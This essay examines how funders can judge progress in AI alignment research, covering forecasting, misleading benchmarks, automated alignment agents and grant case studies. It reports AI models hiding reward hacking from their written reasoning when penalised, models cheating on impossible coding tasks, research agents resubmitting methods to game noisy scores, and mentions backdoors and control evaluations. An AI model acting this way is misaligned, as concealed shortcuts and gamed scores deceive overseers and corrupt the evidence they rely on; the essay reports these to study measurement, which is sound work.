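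Researchers can forecast some results reasonably well. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber and colleagues (2015) had psychologists bet on whether other teams could reproduce published findings. The market prices predicted the outcome correctly in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people. So how a funder combines opinions can matter, as well as whose opinions it asks for.

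In *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), published under its former name, Coefficient Giving scored 743 forecasts that its staff had made about grants. The average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than always saying 50%. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but they could seldom predict outcomes with confidence.

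It takes many forecasts to learn which reviewers are good at picking promising research. If one reviewer is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the worse one still has about a one in five chance of being ahead after 20 yes-or-no forecasts each. After 200, the chance is about 2%. Few alignment reviewers will judge 200 projects, so a funder would have to ask several questions about each project and share the results with other funders. It also couldn't check forecasts about projects it rejected, unless it funded a few of them anyway.

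## What counts as progress in alignment research before the payoff?

A correct forecast by reviewers that a lie detector will work on the next model helps a funder only if the detector's success is relevant to making powerful AI safer. Nobody can measure the payoff in time, so funders rely on proxies such as proofs, papers and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any of these proxies can improve while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

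### How a measure improved while the problem grew

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to look for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

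According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that number rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 shortcuts and about 80 of the final 126. Someone who counted hacking-related words would report a 61% improvement, and someone who counted openly discussed shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, but someone who examined the solutions would find 26% more shortcuts.

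Training strengthens whatever earns more reward. Giving up shortcuts would have lost the model the reward they brought, but leaving them out of its reasoning let it avoid the penalty and keep that reward. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. The increase in hacking may have had another cause. This was also a single small run that wasn't part of any production model.

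Researchers whose funding depends on a score are tempted to pick an easier version of the test, or to try many variants and report the luckiest result. A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a general improvement in the models.

When researchers report that misbehaviour has fallen, funders therefore need to ask how they measured it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. In December Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is stronger evidence of progress if the testers examined the finished work than if they relied on what the models wrote about it.

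The signs of real progress differ between kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Early progress | Tempting proxy | How the proxy misleads | What should lower a funder's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | A proof or refutation of a precise claim, or a more realistic assumption | Number of theorems | Extra assumptions make a claim easier to prove but less relevant | Real systems break a key assumption, or every repair needs a new one |
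| Experiments on how models learn and behave | A correct prediction about models nobody had examined | A striking result on a few models | Small samples often produce strong patterns by chance | The effect disappears in other models or with different wording |
| Methods meant for use | A model behaves better than before, stays useful and withstands a determined attack | Score on a well-known benchmark | The method may hide a behaviour rather than remove it | Attackers undo it cheaply, a simpler method does as well, or the gain shrinks on larger models |
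| Tests that reveal failures | A failure that developers didn't know about and can reproduce | Number of developers using the test | Developers may like a test because it is convenient | A trivial strategy scores well, or scores mostly track general ability |

### Theory

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Checking a proof about AI debate is crisp, but deciding whether its assumptions describe a real AI is fuzzy, and counting theorems doesn't answer that question.

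Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie when an argument has three levels and its fragility, ρ, is 4. If measurements of real scientific arguments showed that ρ was usually 100, the guarantee would shrink to 1 in a million, and the theorem would still be true but almost useless. A funder of debate theory should therefore want this measurement more than another theorem.

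A series of repairs is a bad sign if each one adds an assumption just to exclude the latest counterexample. The repairs to debate have been more encouraging, because they made the assumptions about debaters more realistic and then extended the result to more problems.

### Experiments on how models learn and behave

Experimenters make progress when they find something that holds beyond the models they tested. Researchers found a signal of evaluation awareness in six models, which is better evidence of this than finding it in one. Correctly predicting how strong the signal would be in a seventh would have been better evidence still.

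Striking results from a few models often disappear when more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records also tended to complete more of the harmful tasks. This looked like an important trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

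Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A funder who had paid for a follow-up project after the first seven models would have been acting on a chance correlation.

### Methods meant for use

A team developing a method should compare the same model with and without it, check that the model is still useful, and then let someone try hard to defeat the method. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for much of this in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for proposals.

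The guide's requirements for unlearning show why the attack matters. Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for example about viruses. A model that refuses every question about viruses gets a perfect score on a simple test but may still contain all of that knowledge. The guide cites three studies in which existing methods failed completely to remove the information. It therefore requires applicants to show that attackers with full access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) still can't recover the knowledge.

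Comparing a method with a simple alternative is just as important. The same guide noted in 2025 that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. If a complicated lie detector does no better than asking the model a follow-up question, its accuracy is weak evidence of the value of the research behind it.

### Tests, and the problem of safetywashing

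Benchmarks can mislead a whole field because other researchers use them to judge their own work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score, on a scale from −100% (opposite) to 100% (identical).

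| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

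The tests of ability correlated with each other at only 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more tests of ability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so research that reduces it is unlikely to get credit for an improvement that bigger models would have brought anyway.

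A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. The correlation is calculated across different models, but a researcher can test one model before and after a change and check that its general ability stayed the same. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score. It can help compare ways of making a single model state its confidence more accurately, but across models it almost entirely reflects how many questions each model answers correctly. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one.

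Later studies have found more problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. A funder told that a method reduces "bias" still has to ask which benchmark the researchers used. One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions whose answers are in the text, so they mainly test careful reading. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were wrongly presenting scores on these questions as evidence of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it was often the only bias result companies reported for new models.

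Scoring rules can also reward the wrong behaviour. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

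AgentHarm has a different weakness. It scores agents by how much of a harmful task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The safest-looking of the 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Coefficient Giving deals with this problem in its guide by asking for "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It expects failures caused by confusion to disappear as models become more capable.

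Most benchmarks also test only for known dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested predefined, well-understood risks. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen risks, and just 72 stated which risks they left out. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model working on an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

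### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

When a failure has good benchmarks, progress can now be fast and cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

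The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark while preserving the model's scores in maths, general knowledge and following instructions.

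For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A funder who wants improvements that generalise should therefore pay for several different tests of the same failure.

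The improvements were often partial. In comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed less than a third of the gap. The best agent methods still beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If the scores of 150 useless methods had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best method would typically look about 5 points better than it was.

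Some agents exploited this deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. So a rising score on a public benchmark is now weaker evidence that a grantee has an unusual insight. Grants for human researchers may do more good where benchmarks don't exist yet or where people doubt the existing ones.

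In a further experiment, an agent running on a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's score in a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to how a company might use such agents. But the audit covered the same ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so the score provides little evidence about alignment in general.

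### What those scores leave unmeasured

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes of training.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the central difficulty, which better benchmarks would not remove, is that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study proxies and judge how far the results apply to the real case. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes in such judgements, but with very powerful AI, people might discover a mistake only after they had started using the system.

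They also describe a future in which AI agents do most of the research and humans, like a research funding body, decide what to trust and support. People would keep rewarding work that looks right to them, so the remaining errors would be the ones they are worst at noticing. Funders of human researchers have a milder version of this problem if applicants learn what reviewers like.

Funders can also become overconfident by adding up encouraging results that depend on the same assumption. Suppose a funder thinks an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then sees ten reassuring studies, each with a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence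 either way, the chance of danger is about 5%. That is 50 times as high, even though each study was done correctly. Testing the shared theory would then help the funder much more than an eleventh study of the same kind.

This is an argument, not an experimental finding, from researchers at UK AISI, which funds work on the problems they describe. It applies most strongly to systems that can outwit the people checking them. With today's models, people can often catch errors and try again, which is why the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could improve so quickly.

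### Stronger signs of progress

A prediction stated beforehand is hard to fake. The agents couldn't change their write-ups after seeing results, so they couldn't invent a justification later, but the write-ups didn't forecast how well a method would work. A human team could go further by predicting, for example, that its method will halve the rate of lies on a model ten times as large. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses in advance, but they treated all their findings as exploratory because they had no independent record of the timing and planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

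Results on larger models matter because the payoff depends on systems that don't exist yet. The trend across model sizes is more informative than any single result. A method that reduces lies by 50% on a small model, 30% on a medium one and 10% on a large one would worry me more than a method that reduces them by 25% on all three. Even a steady trend could break if larger models learn to recognise the test.

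Another good sign is that outsiders build on the work, especially if their results would fail if the original were wrong. Coefficient Giving's guide gives the example of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some researchers built models whose backdoors survived safety training, others found ways to detect or remove them, and Coefficient Giving invites applicants to create backdoors that defeat the new defences. This kind of follow-up is much better evidence than citations, and better than a grantee's success in raising more money, which may only show that funders copy each other.

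When AI developers adopt a method, they show that it is practical enough to spend money on. But companies also adopt methods because they are cheap or make a product more pleasant to use, and they can adopt a poor measure, as they did with the bias benchmark BBQ. A funder should ask what a company stopped doing or would do differently because of the research.

Finally, researchers can make progress by showing that an obstacle is real. The failed unlearning methods gave Coefficient Giving a reason to demand a stricter test, which should keep later teams from mistaking hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. A failure is more informative when the attempt was strong. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being workable. Failure by a strong team, which would succeed 80% of the time with a workable approach, lowers that chance to 17%, while failure by a weak team, which would succeed only 20%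 of the time, lowers it only to 44%. Reviewers therefore need to examine a failed project's methods as closely as they would a successful one's.

Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to control evaluations, which test whether people could use an AI safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. One team designs the safeguards, and another plays the malicious AI and tries to get around them. The guide requires a strong attacking team, because stopping a weak attack is little evidence that the safeguards work. These criteria suit experiments and methods best. For new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people, Coefficient Giving mainly asks for a clear account of how the approach would deal with scheming, where an AI hides its real aims. Whether such an account is convincing is again a fuzzy question, and experts often disagree about safety proposals.

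### Lakatos on research programmes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that people should judge a whole research programme over time rather than its individual results. In his account, a programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust when an experiment contradicts the programme's predictions. The programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Newton's physics was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which appeared on schedule after his death.

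This distinction suits alignment research because it doesn't make every failure a reason to stop. At renewal, a funder could list what the researchers changed after each setback and ask what each change let them predict, prove or build. Lakatos thought foundations should refuse to fund degenerating programmes, although he accepted that individuals could reasonably stick with one if they admitted the risk.

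The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so if waiting is reasonable at all, waiting a little longer always seems reasonable. Lakatos's examples include such a recovery. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atoms were made of hydrogen, which implied that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight turned out to be about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and for decades the idea looked hopeless. In the early twentieth century, scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37.

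Debate would have presented a funder with the same difficulty. Lakatos's standard would have counted against it until researchers repaired its known flaw, and in its favour afterwards, but a funder couldn't have used the standard to predict whether they would succeed. The standard could still have been useful in prompting the funder to demand that the researchers explain why they expected a repair to be possible and what partial result within the next grant would show that they were getting closer.

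## How have funders' bets on alignment research turned out?

Funders have been judging progress in alignment research for about ten years, and a few have published both their reasons and what happened next. The fullest record covers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

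MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the group had turned to alignment. From 2013 its main research programme was Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. One question it studied was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

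In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI. Few people outside MIRI worked on the problems it studied, so Open Philanthropy's staff organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI sent them five recent results it considered noteworthy. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

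Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years. One paper's outside reviewer, however, thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

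MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have enough time for discussion. If that was true, a poor review was only weak evidence against the research. But any weak research group could make the same prediction, so a funder can't treat it as a reason to ignore bad reviews. A better reason to doubt the reviews was that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

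Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Staff gave something because they might have misjudged the research, and because MIRI had drawn attention to alignment when almost nobody else was working on it. They expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. At that point they would probably want a stronger case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

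### Larger grants and a failed project

| Date | Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | Period | Main basis for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong doubts about the research, outweighed by other considerations |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | One very positive review of a new result |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | A committee's investigation |
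| February 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | The combined judgements of the same committee |

The 2017 grant paid two and a half times as much per year as the first. Open Philanthropy explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Based on its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

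MIRI was already moving to different research. In 2017 it started a project to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning behind modern neural networks. It kept most of this work private by default, so outsiders couldn't repeat the 2016 exercise. Open Philanthropy described the basic pros and cons of its 2019 grant as similar to those it had given before. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, repeated this assessment for the 2020 grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

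In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that grant as its largest ever. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it would cover about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. Eight months later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had stopped partly because very powerful AI might arrive before such slow work could produce results, so it seemed better to look for something with a real chance of finishing in time.

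MIRI didn't find a research plan it liked better, and in 2023 it made policy and communications its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

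### Did the 2016 criteria give the right answer?

The 2016 reviewers look right about the relevance of Agent Foundations. They had least hope for it if powerful AI came from deep learning, as today's most powerful AI did. The 2017 project was an attempt to avoid that kind of machine learning altogether, so judging it by its relevance to deep learning would probably have counted against it too.

Open Philanthropy didn't apply the test strictly. The enthusiastic reviewer had praised the technical work on one result, which did little to settle how MIRI's research would help with neural networks. The 2017 grant ran until 2020, well past the planned reassessment date, so stopping in 2018 would have taken more than not renewing. The last of the three conditions, some other new benefit, was so broad that almost any active organisation could have met it.

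However, the 2017 project's failure doesn't prove that the reviewers were right about Agent Foundations, which was different research. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, a reader asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered with a personal impression rather than a measure. He said Agent Foundations had been a "slam dunk" at the time because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He also called a later research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

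Sabien could still be right, because a good bet can fail. Suppose a funder in 2017 gave MIRI a 5% chance of producing benefits worth 50 times the grant. The expected return would have been 2.5 times the cost, which is excellent. If the true chance was 1%, the expected return was only half the cost, and the grant was a mistake. But the project would fail 95% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so we can infer almost nothing from its failure about which chance was correct. Sixty similar bets would be more informative. The probability of at least one success would be 95% if each bet had a 5% chance, but only 45% if each had a 1% chance.

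Open Philanthropy had also hoped for benefits from MIRI beyond its research, such as bringing more people into the field, and it got some of them. For example, MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for other groups, including Redwood Research. These benefits are a reasonable argument for the early grants but a weaker one for the larger grants, because a funder who mainly wanted more researchers or workspaces could have paid for those directly.

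So the criteria led to a sensible judgment of the research that the reviewers had read. But Open Philanthropy's next three grants totalled $14.1 million, and much of that money paid for research that outsiders couldn't read.

### A review of 23 small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many for work on AI risk. In the larger of two early rounds, described in its *April 2019* (2019), it gave 21 grantees a total of $875,150. After receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, it had reopened applications for two weeks.

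Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews what grantees from both rounds had done with the money after at least two years. Sempere searched the web and two forums for each grantee, followed up with a few, and graded the results against what one might have expected when the fund made the grant.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
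| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with little information all succeeded too, the share would be 74%. Sempere gave a lower success rate of 30 to 40%, found it disappointing at first, and then suggested it might be about right for a fund practising hits-based giving.

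The missing information matters because it covers more than a third of the money. Sempere first assumed that grantees with no visible results had probably failed, but after following up on some of them, found that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder who judged grantees only by what a search turns up would penalise people who don't publicise their work, and might reward people who do little but publicise it well.

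The grades don't measure whether the grants made AI safer. One of the two public examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere graded the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere pointed out that the grant's value mostly depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which is hard to find out. The other public example is a community centre in Moscow, so neither example tests how well the fund picked research.

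The grades are also one person's judgement after a quick look. Sempere excluded five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He kept most of the individual assessments private to avoid hurting grantees who had taken sensible risks, so nobody else can check the grades. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. That pattern might still help a funder, but relying on it would favour people who can afford to work unpaid first.

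### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Companies can end their own alignment research without giving a public explanation like Open Philanthropy's. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling the promise the largest investment in alignment ever made.

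OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months later. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the work said the team never received close to the promised share. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2%.

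OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the computing power it had secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units, the team might have been due 5 units a year for four years. But one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI could also have meant 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The team could then receive as little as a fifth of what it expected in the first year, and OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule. The company could have avoided this by stating how much it would provide each year.

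The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever helped the board fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence in the company to get it more. If they were right, the largest public commitment to alignment research at the time depended on one person's standing with management.

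The team published at least one notable result, in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But the team's results don't seem to have determined what happened to it. OpenAI had defined success as convincing experts in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved. The four-year goal wasn't due until 2027, and the announcement set no earlier milestones.

After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted close feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. That is a defensible approach to alignment research, but Altman and Brockman published their statement after the team's leaders had resigned, and they didn't say that anyone had reviewed the team's work and found it unpromising.

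We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI disbanded the team too early. Some of the work carried on inside the company, which planned to fold the team into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). Other safety researchers left over the following months (Fortune, 2024). Automating alignment research has since made progress elsewhere. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents reduced ten well-measured failures. This makes the original plan look more reasonable, but those failures were much easier to measure than the ones OpenAI's team most wanted to prevent.

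### How Manifund valued its grant to Timaeus

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a regranting programme for AI safety, has tried to estimate the value of its early bets. The best known is Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000 for what was then a six-month project. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant.

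Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the original $143,000 for Timaeus as if it had been an investment in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that growth rate, the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

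The answer depends heavily on the 20%. At 10%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, and at 50%, roughly Timaeus's share of Resolution's founding team, it would be worth $19 million. If Coefficient Giving had granted half as much to the same people for the same research, the value of Manifund's bet would also have halved. So the calculation measures how much money Timaeus and its successor attracted, rather than what they discovered.

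It also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. If that share were a fifth, the 2023 investors' stake would have shrunk by a fifth in each of the next three years, to about half its original size. The $143,000 would then be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget.

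Nobody has offered to buy the stake at any of these prices. Supporters of impact markets want donors to be able to sell the credit for successful grants, as investors sell shares. But *What happened to impact markets* says that Manifund's small-scale tests of the idea "didn't pan out".

In its 2026 review of its grants, which is also an appeal for donations, Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based. That reasoning is valid if Manifund measures the successes by their real benefits. One grant that greatly reduced the danger from AI would justify hundreds of failures, so it wouldn't matter that Manifund picked a handful of successes from the 331 grants in its records. But if Manifund measures success by later fundraising, one large grant from another funder can make the whole programme look worthwhile.

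Some other examples in the review are more convincing because other researchers use the funded work, which is closer to what a funder wants than a larger budget. Manifund gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom, who later built tools that Google DeepMind and other groups use to study the insides of AI models. Another $190,000 helped create WMDP, a set of about 3,600 questions that became the standard test for whether a model has unlearned dangerous knowledge.

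### What follow-on money can show

Later funding is not a reliable sign of good research. MIRI's income rose from $1.6 million in 2015 to about $6.4 million in 2020, the year its leaders gave up on their main project. By Manifund's method, a 2015 donation would have quadrupled in value over that period.

Later funders often don't judge a project independently. In its 2025 account of regranting, Manifund wrote that public comments from two of its regrantors had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund gave $455,000 a few months after the first grant. Treating this money as separate evidence that the regrantors were right would partly count their opinion twice. Funders also share advisers. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy while sitting on the panel that reviewed proposals for the Future of Life Institute's 2015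 grant round. A year later he was one of the four advisers on MIRI's papers.

Suppose one project in five is good, and advisers judge projects correctly 70% of the time. One favourable opinion raises the chance that a project is good from 20% to 37%, and three independent ones raise it to 76%. If three funders rely on the same adviser, the chance stays at 37%, however much money they give. Real funders fall somewhere in between, because they talk to one another but also do some investigating of their own.

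Later funding is still some evidence. When Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025, its investigators could examine nearly two years of the group's research, whereas the regrantors had backed little more than a plan. Funding from a former skeptic of a project would be better evidence than funding from a group that had liked it from the start. Money from those who need the results, such as a company paying to use a tool, would also be less likely to reflect the shared opinions of a few funders.

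An early grant can also make later ones possible. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, said that Manifund's support let the group start months earlier. That claim is more modest and more believable than the $7.6 million figure. But because the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded Timaeus so soon afterward, Manifund may have paid for a head start rather than for the group's existence. Valuing the grant would require estimating how much those months of research were worth.

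A lack of later funding is also hard to interpret, because a good project could miss out if each funder waits for another to pay. Manifund complains about this problem, which it calls "funder chicken". One commenter on Manifund's post recalled grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund saying they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so.

### How little outsiders have checked

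The 23 grants that Sempere graded were worth $803,650, less than 0.25% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI went much deeper, but the funder organised it to decide on a grant, and it covered five results from one group.

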